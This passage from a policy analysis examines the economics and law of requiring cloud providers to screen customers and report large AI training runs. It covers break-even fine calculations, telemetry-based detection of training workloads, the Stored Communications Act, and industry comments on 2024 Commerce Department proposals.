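The provider usually doesn't know which applicants are barred. Suppose that 1 percent of them are, and that screening also drives away 2 percent who are lawful. For each applicant screened, the provider avoids an average of $2 million multiplied by *p* in fines and gives up $900,000 in profit (3 percent of $30 million). Screening now breaks even when *p* is 45 percent, or 4.5 percent if the provider re-lets 90 percent of the capacity.

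| Case | Break-even chance of punishment, nothing re-let | Break-even chance, 90% re-let |
|---|---|---|
| Customer known to be barred | 15% | 1.5% |
| Unknown applicants: 1% barred, 2% lawful but lost | 45% | 4.5% |
| Unknown applicants: 0.1% barred, 2% lawful but lost | above 100% | 31.5% |

These figures exclude the cost of the check, which hardly matters for contracts of this size. The government's $39 is too small to change the rounded percentages. Even a $10,000 investigation by outside lawyers would raise them from 45 to 45.5 percent and from 4.5 to 5 percent.

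Lost lawful customers matter far more, accounting for $600,000 of the $900,000 in the second case. If the provider has no one else to take the machines, cutting their share from 2 percent to 1.9 percent is worth $30,000 per applicant, so it should be willing to pay for a slower, more expensive check that raises fewer false alarms. Rules that specify the required documents but not the method of checking allow it to do this.

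The last row of the table shows what happens when barred customers are rare. Without re-letting, even certain punishment would not make screening profitable, because the provider loses 20 lawful customers for each barred one it catches. At this margin and fine, screening can be profitable only if that number is a little under six or lower. A provider whose customers are nearly all harmless might therefore reasonably decide, on financial grounds, not to screen. Data centers built around Chinese renters are at the other extreme, because *b* is large and the provider can easily find the customers at issue.

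Re-letting 90 percent of the refused capacity instead of none shifts the break-even as much as making the fine ten times larger. The capacity shortage of 2026 may therefore encourage compliance more than any penalty Congress is likely to pass. But regulators cannot control the shortage, and a provider that builds its compliance department during a boom could cut the department's funding in a slump, when each refused contract means more lost revenue.

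The appropriate margin depends on whether the provider has already built the capacity. Once a provider has installed its chips, refusing a customer saves little besides electricity, because the provider has to pay for the machines anyway. CoreWeave's operating margin was 6 percent in the third quarter, but 62 percent on an adjusted measure that excludes depreciation (the yearly write-down of its equipment), interest and tax. At 62 percent, the break-even for a customer known to be barred roughly doubles, to 31 percent without re-letting and 3.1 percent with it. For capacity the provider has not yet built, a figure closer to the ordinary operating margin makes more sense.

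### Punishment as a price

The condition is a version of the economist Gary Becker's argument in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker proposed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives, and that the expected punishment is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A government can therefore catch fewer offenders and still deter as many people if it raises the penalty. Catching offenders takes investigators and courts, while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing to impose, so Becker's reasoning favours large fines with few inspections.

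A fine has to be 20 times the gain to deter a provider that has a 5 percent chance of being caught. If a provider would earn $30 million from a $100 million contract with a barred customer, and could not rent the machines to anyone else, the fine would have to be $600 million. That is six times the value of the contract, and the 2024 proposal allowed fines of only twice the value. If the provider could rent 90 percent of the capacity to other customers, its gain from the barred customer would fall to $3 million, and a $60 million fine would be enough.

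A company can't pay more than it has, so it ignores any part of a penalty beyond that amount, as Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A $200 million fine would take about 1 percent of AWS's quarterly operating income and nearly all of CoreWeave's. CoreWeave carries about $46.9 billion of debt, against a market value of $31.6 billion after its shares jumped in November. It could surely survive one such fine, but a smaller, equally indebted neocloud might not. The smaller company's owners could decide to take the risk because its lenders would bear part of the loss.

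Cloud screening also differs from the cases Becker mainly had in mind because the provider isn't the wrongdoer. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) analyses rules of this kind, which punish a third party for failing to withhold something a wrongdoer needs. Two of his conditions for such a rule to work are that the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and that the wrongdoer can't find a more accommodating gatekeeper. Cloud providers meet the first condition fairly well when the task is to find out who owns a company. They do badly on the second, at least while some countries have no such rule.

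In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a company's own monitoring also makes it easier for the government to discover violations. If the company is liable for any violation the government discovers, more monitoring can mean more fines, so it may prefer to monitor less. Suppose a cloud company starts checking its existing customers and finds that it has served a barred one for two years. It now has a record of its own violation, whereas if it had never checked, it might have been able to say that it did not know.

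The usual remedy is to reduce the penalty for companies that look for violations and report them, and to punish those that don't look. Arlen and Kraakman argued for combining liability with such duties in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). The 2024 proposal included the second part, penalizing providers that had no identification program. Those penalties would apply regardless of how many barred customers a provider had, so even a provider with almost none would have a reason to comply.

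But the provider then has a reason to buy the cheapest screening program that will satisfy an inspector. A regulator can prevent this only by testing the program, for example by sending in applicants with false papers.

### Checks that providers already run

Providers already screen for payment fraud and for large customers who can't pay, and they usually limit how many machines a new account can rent. Know-your-customer rules therefore add less than the full cost of a check, and some customers who dislike giving documents have already left.

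However, fraud teams use these checks only to find out whether the bill will be paid. A front company with a good bank balance passes easily, and so does an honest foreign business whose owners are on a restricted list. When customers pay in advance, the provider has much less commercial reason to investigate where the money came from, and CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Microsoft, which is owed $7.2 billion by OpenAI, has a strong reason to know its customer well.

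### Reputation and government contracts

The fine may be smaller than the other losses. A provider caught renting chips to a sanctioned company could lose public contracts, have trouble getting export licences, or be called before a congressional committee. If those losses came to $1 billion, the break-even for the unknown applicants above would fall from 45 percent to 7.5 percent. It would fall below 1 percent if the provider could also re-let 90 percent of the capacity.

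Losing public contracts is probably the most serious risk for a provider that fails to screen customers. The US Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022 to share cloud work worth up to $9 billion, and NATO signed a new agreement with AWS in 2026. US federal agencies can exclude a company from new contracts for misconduct, generally for up to three years. A provider with a large government business therefore has a reason to screen that a neocloud serving private developers may not have.

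The government would find it awkward to bar a cloud provider from contracts if that provider is one of the four companies that run the government's own systems. An official might hesitate for the same reason a provider hesitates to cut off its largest customer. The threat of exclusion is more believable against a smaller supplier, or when it means losing a bid without explanation.

Damage to reputation among ordinary customers looks smaller than companies suggest. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that polluting companies lost market value when their violations became known, but only about as much as the legal penalties would explain. Studies of fraud against customers or investors find much larger losses. The difference makes sense, because customers who would leave a company for cheating them mostly stay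 when it harms somebody else. A bank that rents servers from a provider does not get worse service because the provider also rented servers to a barred laboratory.

If hackers used rented machines to attack a provider's own customers, those customers would have a reason to leave. Concern for its reputation therefore probably gives a provider a stronger incentive to screen for hackers than to screen customers for compliance with export controls or training-report rules.

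### Rivals who do not screen

Lawful customers who dislike the paperwork will leave only if they can avoid it elsewhere. If every provider asks for the same documents, a provider loses mainly the customers it flags by mistake. If this reduces the lawful customers lost in the example from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the break-even falls from 45 percent to 22.5 percent, or to about 2.3 percent with re-letting.

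A provider can sensibly oppose screening customers on its own but support a rule that binds its competitors too. It can also support a rule for US companies and then object when foreign companies escape it. An observer can't infer much from either position about whether the provider cares who its customers are.

During a chip shortage, a provider that screens customers loses less business to rivals that don't, because those rivals are also full. A developer who leaves AWS to avoid screening may wait months for chips elsewhere. A provider that introduced checks in 2026, while chips are scarce, would therefore lose little business. For the same reason, the number of customers who leave in 2026 would be a poor guide to how many would leave when chips are easy to get.

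The contract value in the condition should include future business, so losing a customer early costs the provider more than the value of the current contract. A start-up that rents $1 million of computing this year could rent $100 million in three years, and it may well stay with the provider where it first built its systems.

### Compliance costs and size

A screening program has a large fixed cost, because a provider has to write the procedures, buy the software and know the law whether it has ten applicants or ten million. If this costs $2 million a year, it takes a tenth of the revenue of a neocloud with $20 million in sales, but only about 0.001 percent of the revenue of AWS, whose sales are running at $184 billion a year. AWS would need a far bigger program, perhaps hundreds of times bigger, but not the 9,200 times bigger that would make the burden equal.

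Under this condition, the fixed cost alone can make voluntary screening unprofitable. If the small neocloud has 20 applicants a year for contracts of $1 million, its program costs $100,000 per applicant. If 1 percent of applicants are barred and the fine is twice the contract, screening saves the company at most an average of $20,000 per applicant in fines, even if punishment is certain. No amount of inspection would therefore make voluntary screening worthwhile for this company. A flat minimum fine, such as the $250,000 in the 2024 proposal, doesn't change the result because it is smaller than the $2 million fine already assumed.

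A common rule can therefore help large providers against small ones. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) describes this general strategy, in which a company can gain from a burden on its whole industry if its competitors bear more of it. The figures don't prove that hyperscalers want customer checks for this reason. But hyperscalers can afford to support the checks, and a small provider that objects may be right about the strain on its finances.

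CoreWeave is a neocloud, but it had $3.66 billion in revenue in one quarter and sells large contracts to customers such as OpenAI, Cohere and Jane Street, so it has few checks to make and plenty of revenue to cover their cost. The companies most at risk are small providers and resellers with many small foreign customers. Their disadvantage would shrink somewhat if specialist firms sold identity checks individually, although a small provider would still need someone who could tell when an answer looked wrong.

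### Where the condition fails

The condition treats the provider as one decision-maker that receives all the gains and bears all the losses, but within a company these fall on different people. A salesperson on a 1 percent commission earns $1 million if the $100 million contract closes and nothing if the compliance department refuses it. Shareholders would pay any fine years later, when he may be working somewhere else. His own chance of punishment is close to zero, yet he is the person who talks to the customer and hears who will really use the machines.

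A provider can correct some of this by letting compliance staff block a sale, or by taking back commissions on contracts that later break the rules. Both measures irritate the salespeople who bring in revenue. Senior managers with quarterly targets face a milder form of the same temptation. A company may also set its compliance budget by habit rather than by weighing risks, as TD Bank did when it held compliance spending down as its business grew.

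A delayed fine also matters less to the company, which collects the rent this year, while an investigation might take five years. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a fine five years away counts for about 62 percent of its face value, which raises the break-even for a customer known to be barred from 15 to 24 percent.

Another weak assumption is that screening catches every barred customer. If it catches only half, the provider still annoys all the lawful ones, and the break-even for the unknown applicants rises from 45 percent to 75 percent (7.5 percent with re-letting). Sophisticated evaders are presumably the hardest to catch and the ones the government cares about most. Nobody knows *p* either, because there has been too little enforcement against cloud providers to estimate it, so a manager can pick whatever number supports the decision he already prefers.

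Neoclouds that turn away a customer can lose financing as well as profit. CoreWeave funds its growth partly with loans backed by customer contracts, so losing a contract can also mean losing a loan and the chips it would have bought, which the company would have rented to others. Renting the capacity to other customers helps less in this case, because a lender may accept a ten-year commitment from a famous developer as security but refuse one-month contracts from many small customers.

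In a shortage, some lawful customers could have reason to fear a provider that screens too eagerly. If prices have risen 20 percent since a customer signed its contract, the provider would earn more by dropping that customer and renting the machines to the next in line. A failed identity check might give the provider a way out of the contract.

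## Whether a provider can recognise and report a large training run

Identity checks rely mostly on what a customer tells the provider, but to report a training run, the provider has to work out what the customer is doing with the machines, usually without reading the customer's code or data. Many providers' contracts bar them from looking at customer data except in narrow circumstances, according to the Software Alliance (2024), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle.

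### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that a provider could play in AI regulation: protecting customers' models from theft, keeping records of how customers use its machines, verifying what customers say about their work, and cutting off customers that break the rules. Reporting to the government is a further duty that draws on the records. If the provider doesn't verify customers' claims, its report on the purpose of a job only repeats what the customer said.

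Heim and colleagues studied what providers already record by reading a sample of privacy policies and interviewing six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Information | What it shows | Whether providers hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses | Who uses the account, and from where | Yes, but a customer can falsify much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes, for billing |
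| Power draw, traffic between machines | How hard the machines work, and whether they work together | Yes, for maintenance |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | How much of the chip's speed the customer uses | Some do |
| Code, training data and settings | What the customer is building | No |

Customers would struggle to falsify the billing records because the provider creates them. Network records can help the provider tell what the chips are being used for. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. A company that serves a chatbot, by contrast, constantly exchanges data with its users.

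How much a provider sees also depends on what it rents out. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which they install all the software themselves. The provider still controls the network and can measure electricity use, but it may have no software of its own on the machine to monitor the chips' activity.

### Estimating the size of a run

Multiplying chips, hours and peak speed, as Egan and Heim proposed, gives only an upper limit. A closer estimate also allows for utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer achieves in practice:

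**operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so utilisation is well below 100 percent in large training runs.

President Biden's order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely rented chip, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the threshold in about 289 days, while 100,000 take about 29 days. In both cases, the customer uses roughly 69 million chip-hours.

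In a similar example, Heim and colleagues reach the same threshold with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. By the formula, that run would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 chips would have been enough to reach the threshold.

At $2 per chip-hour, a low rate for late 2026, the run in the example costs about $139 million. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives on-demand rates of about $2 to $12 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39, at which the run would cost $235 million. AWS charged $5.97 for prepaid H100 capacity, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), which would raise the cost to $415 million. Both sources sell or promote AI services, but anyone can check the list prices they quote. A customer this large would negotiate a discount, and newer chips do more work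 per hour, so $139 million is a reasonable floor for a rough calculation.

A final training run costing $140 million equals about 4 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and 0.3 percent of AWS's. The customer's whole account is probably worth more than the run. If experiments and repeated attempts bring total usage to two to four times the final run, as Egan and Heim suggested, the customer would pay between $280 million and $560 million. A neocloud's managers would therefore immediately notice the loss of one reportable customer.

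### Where the estimate breaks

A provider with only billing records doesn't know how much of the chips' capacity a customer used. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 180 days. At full speed they would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the 10²⁶ threshold, but at 40 percent they would perform 6 × 10²⁵, which is under it. The provider can be sure that the customer stayed below the threshold only if the customer used less than about 28 million chip-hours. The estimate also depends on the number format, because an H100 runs about twice as fast in a less precise format that some developers use for part of their training.

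The customer might use the same chips to train three small models, or to train one model for a month and then answer users' questions. The bill looks the same in each case, so the provider also needs to know what the chips were used for.

If a developer uses several providers, each sees only its own part of the computing. Developers may do this without trying to avoid reporting; OpenAI, for example, rents from at least four companies. Heim and colleagues argued that a threshold slightly above the compute used for current models would make deliberate splitting difficult, because a next-generation model takes about ten times as much compute and its developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. This applies to runs far above the threshold, but a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations split evenly between two providers would stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ at both. Heim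 and colleagues suggest that providers also record how fast a customer is computing, which can reveal a very large operation before the total does. Providers could share information about customers, although sharing such details with competitors may violate antitrust law.

Besides using more efficient training methods, a developer can stay below a threshold by further training a model that someone else has published. The provider then sees only the additional compute, which may be a small fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

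### Telling training from other work

Training differs physically from inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers. During training, the chips run data through the model (the forward pass), work backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Inference uses only the forward pass. In much large-scale training the chips also work in step, so power consumption rises and falls in a regular cycle.

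There was already reason to doubt the Software Alliance when it told the Commerce Department in April 2024 that providers lacked the technical ability to distinguish between uses of large amounts of compute. The providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed often collected the relevant data to tune their services, and earlier researchers had used similar data to tell AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy. But those researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a provider faces. Heim and colleagues also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high, because each mistake could lead a provider to give a customer's name to a regulator.

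*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) makes the Software Alliance's claim harder to defend. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 162 workloads on nine models of chip and trained a program to recognise which were ML training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the jobs that weren't training. Collecting the readings doesn't slow the customer's work or expose its model or data.

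In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used only the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 to distinguish training from inference and from non-AI work. Their program was 97 percent accurate on models it had not seen before. But their probe took ten million samples a second, far more than a data center's ordinary meters provide.

An ordinary meter measuring a whole building's power use may be enough to detect a training run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a facility's power consumption and searched it for the repeating pattern that training produces. With two readings a second, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

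None of these researchers tested their method on a real cluster large enough for a reportable training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Kimpson and colleagues used simulations. The programs also only detect training, and most training is far too small to report. A provider would do better to start with its billing records and run the program only on its largest customers. If it ran Rahman and Tajdari's program on 100,000 jobs that were not training, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. If it first excluded every customer below 28 million chip-hours and had 20 non-training customers left, it could expect fewer than one false alarm.

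A customer that disguises its work is harder to catch. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the most difficult disguised workloads. But when Kimpson and colleagues monitored for a full day, they still detected the best disguise they tried in at least 87 percent of runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. If the same held for the $139 million run, which nobody has shown, hiding it would cost at least another $129 million. A cloud customer would pay that money to the provider, so the provider would earn more if the run were hidden.

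*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model produces many answers and the developer then adjusts it according to how good they were. Producing the answers is inference, even though it is part of training. A classifier that worked in 2026 might need frequent retraining, which somebody would have to pay for.

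Even if a provider could identify every large training run, it could not complete the report that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in January 2024, which would also have had to cover the customer's training practices and cybersecurity. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and ten other business groups told the Commerce Department that providers do not readily have this information about their customers. The US-China Business Council added that customers were extremely unlikely to provide it for reporting to the US government. The trade groups are persuasive on this point, because billing records and power measurements do not show how well a customer protects its model. A report limited to the customer's identity, chips, hours and probable type of work would be much easier to produce.

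### A reason not to measure

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider had to report only the training runs it knew about, although wilful blindness could count as knowledge.

Suppose two providers each rent 10,000 chips to a foreign developer for nine months. One analyses the readings its engineers already collect and concludes that the developer is almost certainly training a single large model. It then has 15 days to report. The other never analyses the readings, and can say that it knew only how many chips it had rented out. The first provider has more paperwork and may anger its customer. If the customer leaves and the chips stand idle, the provider loses about $42 million on a $139 million contract, at the 30 percent margin used earlier.

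The rule against wilful blindness limits this advantage, but perhaps not by much. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe that a fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A provider that switched off its monitoring when a foreign developer signed up would risk liability, as would a sales manager who told staff in writing not to ask what the chips were for. But a provider that had never bought the monitoring could say it was saving money. The export-control definition of knowledge also covers conscious disregard of known facts, which may be easier to prove, but an official would still have to show what the provider knew.

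A provider can't credibly claim to be unaware of large training runs by its very largest customers. A provider that builds a 100,000-chip cluster for an AI developer discusses the network with the developer's engineers and probably reads about the resulting model in the news. The incentive to remain unaware matters more for orders around the threshold, for customers who mix training with other work, and for resellers whose own customers the provider never meets.

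A provider that does measure can still choose how readily to flag a customer. Rahman and Tajdari's program gives a probability of training, and whoever runs it sets the threshold for flagging. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set a low threshold to avoid missing anything, and a provider to set a higher one to avoid flagging legitimate customers. If the rule doesn't fix the threshold, the provider can set it high enough to file few reports and still truthfully say that it monitors every customer.

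BIS could remove much of a provider's incentive not to analyse its data by tying the reporting duty to something the provider cannot avoid knowing, such as the size of the bill. For example, a rule could presume training whenever a customer used more than 28 million H100-hours in one cluster. The provider would then have a reason to analyse its data, since readings that indicated inference would let it rebut the presumption and spare the customer a report. However, a provider without such readings would have to report companies that were only serving chatbots. BIS later used presumed knowledge for a different purpose in its remote-access rule of November 2026.

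### Privacy and the Stored Communications Act

A provider that recognised a training run might still have broken the law by reporting it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with a few narrow exceptions. BIS did not mention the Act in its proposal.

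Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, point out that the services covered by the Act closely match the BIS definition of cloud infrastructure. BIS based its proposal on executive orders and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. An executive order cannot override a statute, and Salgado and Litt argue that a general emergency law does not override a later, more specific one. Congress did not add an exception for national emergencies to the Stored Communications Act.

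This conclusion is convenient for providers, but they did not invent it. Salgado was a director at Google for 13 years, but Litt was the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies and had little obvious reason to look for limits on government access. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a non-profit that works on privacy, reached the same conclusion.

The emergency law allows the president to require "complete information" about the transactions it covers, and the Commerce Department could reply that these include cloud contracts. It could also argue that a company does not offer its service "to the public" if it leases whole clusters to a few developers under individually negotiated contracts. No court has ruled on either argument in this setting, because the proposal never became a final rule. The conflict looks serious enough that a cautious provider would have waited for a ruling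 before reporting anyone.

Heim and colleagues answer the privacy objection by arguing that providers can identify the type and size of a job from metadata, such as chip-hours and power draw, without seeing code or training data. This is a good answer to a developer who worries about trade secrets, but it doesn't solve the legal problem, because the Stored Communications Act protects records about a customer as well as the content of its communications. According to the Software Alliance, the government would need a subpoena for a customer's name and payment details, a court order for the number of operations and the dates of the run, and a warrant for any information that revealed the substance of a communication. A provider is therefore allowed to count a customer's chip-hours but not to volunteer the count to the Commerce Department.

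The Center for Democracy & Technology did not think the proposal's record-keeping duties violated the Act, although it objected to their effect on privacy. BIS could require providers to keep usage records and then subpoena them in a particular investigation. This would work well after an incident, but it would be much less useful for discovering an unknown training run, because an official has to know which customer to ask about.

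The Act also allows providers to give records other than the content of communications to anyone except a government body. So it would not prevent providers from comparing customers' totals to spot a training run split across several providers, though their contracts or antitrust law might.

The Act also makes an exception for disclosures to which the customer consents. A provider could put consent into its contract, and a developer who needed 100,000 chips would probably sign. It is unclear whether a court would accept consent that the government had told the provider to obtain. The Software Alliance proposed the simpler solution that foreign customers report their own compute use to the government and providers only check that they have done so.

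### Duties on developers and cluster owners

Lawmakers have mostly put reporting duties on developers. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a second reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule applied to US developers and to owners of large computing clusters, and it rested mainly on Biden's AI order and the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to survey American industry.

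They would have reported every quarter on their plans for the following six months, and BIS would then have sent further questions. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster with fast connections. The cluster threshold equals the peak speed of 100,000 chips in the example above, so a reportable cluster could complete a reportable run in about a month. A cluster of 10,000 chips could complete the same run in 289 days, and its owner would not have had to declare the cluster.

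This proposal largely avoided the Stored Communications Act, since developers would report on themselves and cluster owners would report on their own machines. It also posed less commercial risk to providers, because customers have little reason to mind if the government learns how many chips their provider owns. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

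A late version of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required cluster operators to have written procedures for identifying any customer using enough compute to train a covered model and assessing whether the customer intended to train one. A covered model was generally one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Operators would also have had to be able to shut down the machines involved, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee.

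This clause covered American as well as foreign customers, and it applied as soon as a customer had enough compute, regardless of what the operator knew about how the compute would be used. An operator would have gained nothing by staying ignorant, because failing to make the assessment was itself a violation. However, the operator could still have accepted a customer's denial too easily.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Compute threshold | Position in November 2026 |
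|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal of September 2024 | US developers and cluster owners | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster of 10²⁰ a second | Not finalised |
| California SB 1047 | Developers and cluster operators | 10²⁶ | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act | Developers | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California SB 53 | Developers | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |

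The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring that the training run itself be reported. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. At $2 per chip-hour, a contract for that much compute would cost about $14 million.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and requires developers of models above the threshold to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's law is similar. Neither requires developers to give notice before or during each large run, so officials may first learn of a model when its developer releases it. None of the three laws requires cloud providers to report their customers' training.

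### Whether developer reports are enough

A developer is much better placed than its cloud provider to report a training run. It knows the utilisation, the number format, which jobs belonged to the final model, and how it protects the weights. It can also add up its compute use across all its providers and its own data centres. When the developer reports, the provider doesn't have to inform on a customer and risk losing business. For well-known developers who obey the law, a second full report from the provider would add little.

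Requiring developers to report is less useful when the government cannot enforce the requirement. The EU rules apply to models that developers put on the European market, and the American state laws would be difficult to enforce against a foreign company with no business in the state. A foreign laboratory could train a model on rented American chips and release it only at home, or never release it. The cloud provider might then be the only company subject to US law with any record of the training run. The 2024 cloud proposal was about foreign customers, the group for which developer reporting laws are the weakest substitute.

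Officials could also use provider records to check developers' reporting. They could compare the customers that used more than 28 million chip-hours with the developers that had filed reports, and ask about any customer that had not filed. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could demand proof of notification before granting access to its machines. This would cost very little, and if every provider asked for the same proof, customers could not avoid the requirement by switching providers.

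This check would more easily catch a developer that filed no report than one that filed a false number. If total usage is normally two to four times the final run, a customer that used 4 × 10²⁶ operations might have trained a model with anything from 1 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶. A developer whose final run used 2 × 10²⁶ could therefore report half that figure without looking unusual. To narrow the range, the provider would have to classify the customer's jobs over the whole period, and the developer might have to explain the gaps.

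The check is also weak when the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google, or when one owns a large part of the other. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, because both profit from fast progress. They propose outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. A power meter owned and read by the regulator might also help, since Kimpson and colleagues designed their method to work without trusting the company that runs the building. The regulator would still need legal authority to install the meter and enough trained staff to investigate suspicious readings.

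## What cloud companies told regulators and Congress

The Commerce Department received 522 comments on its 2024 proposal, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman, 2024) puts the number at nearly 500. The main cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the identity checks as BIS had drafted them. Their objections could be right even though they had sales to protect. One way to judge the objections is to ask whether a provider with no profit at stake, such as a public laboratory that rents out machines at cost, would also make them.

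### Who spoke for the cloud companies

Amazon Web Services argued that the Commerce Department's proposed rule could push customers towards foreign providers and "less secure on-premises infrastructure" (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft and Google Cloud had already defended the security of their platforms and warned against regulation when the department first asked for comments (Friedman, 2021, *Cloud Service Providers Argue for 'Risk-Based Approach' To Prevent Abuse*).

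Trade associations made the longest arguments. Microsoft and Oracle belong to the Software Alliance, and Amazon and Google belong to CCIA. CCIA filed its own comment and signed a joint letter with ten other groups. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), or i2Coalition, represents mostly small and medium-sized companies. An association usually asks for what its members can agree on, so its comment is weaker evidence of a member's views than the member's own filing.

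Some used the proposal to pursue other disputes. NetChoice (2024), another trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, complained that parts of it would make the government more dependent on a single technology vendor, by which it probably meant Microsoft.

### Checking every customer to find the foreign ones

The identity checks were for foreign customers, but *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* and the i2Coalition's comment both argue at length that a provider can't tell who is foreign without questioning every customer. The Software Alliance added that providers' staff would have to assess documents in different languages and search for the owners of every company, including publicly traded ones that pose little risk.

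BIS's draft only required a provider to make reasonable efforts to confirm that a customer was American, but it didn't explain how much effort was reasonable. A provider facing a $250,000 penalty would probably ask for too many documents.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed letting a provider treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from a US IP address, gave a US billing address, or certified that it was a US person. This would spare nearly all Americans the paperwork, but it would also let hackers through. *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024) describes how they can invent an American persona and sign up through an American IP address. The coalition also wanted to exempt all mass-market services, where hackers can most easily open the small, short-lived accounts that worried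 President Trump in 2021.

A public laboratory would face the same problem and would also have reason to worry about its users' privacy. CCIA warned that providers would collect sensitive data that foreign adversaries could target, that the checks might conflict with privacy laws in sixteen states and in Europe, and that foreign governments might copy the checks to find dissidents and journalists. Privacy and consumer groups raised related concerns in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) and the Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024). The Global Network Initiative isn't entirely separate from the industry, since its members include Google and Microsoft as well as human-rights organisations. Still, the privacy harm falls on customers, so a group could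 object to it without a commercial motive.

The objection is much weaker for AI training. A developer negotiating for 10,000 chips has already identified itself to the sales team, and a rule that applied only above a certain amount of compute would not affect ordinary users.

### False identities

Several commenters argued that criminals would lie about who they were. CCIA listed stolen identities, hijacked accounts and faked IP addresses as easy ways around identity checks. It also pointed to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that worked through routers and security cameras it had taken over. Such a group doesn't need a cloud account in its own name, and may not need one at all. The Institute for Security and Technology expected some hackers to pay Americans to sign up for them, and thought the checks would be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state attackers.

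The industry's main authority on identity checks was a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might enlarge the market for stolen identities. CCIA, the i2Coalition, the joint letter and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) all relied on it.

The committee is less independent than its title suggests, because its members are executives of telecommunications and technology companies. Its chairman at the time, Scott Charney, was a Microsoft vice president. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the committee admitted that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the tradeoffs. The coalition treated this as a point against the rule, but it equally means that nobody had shown the checks would fail. The committee also left open the possibility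 of adopting the checks later, recommending that they be considered again after the industry had agreed on best practices.

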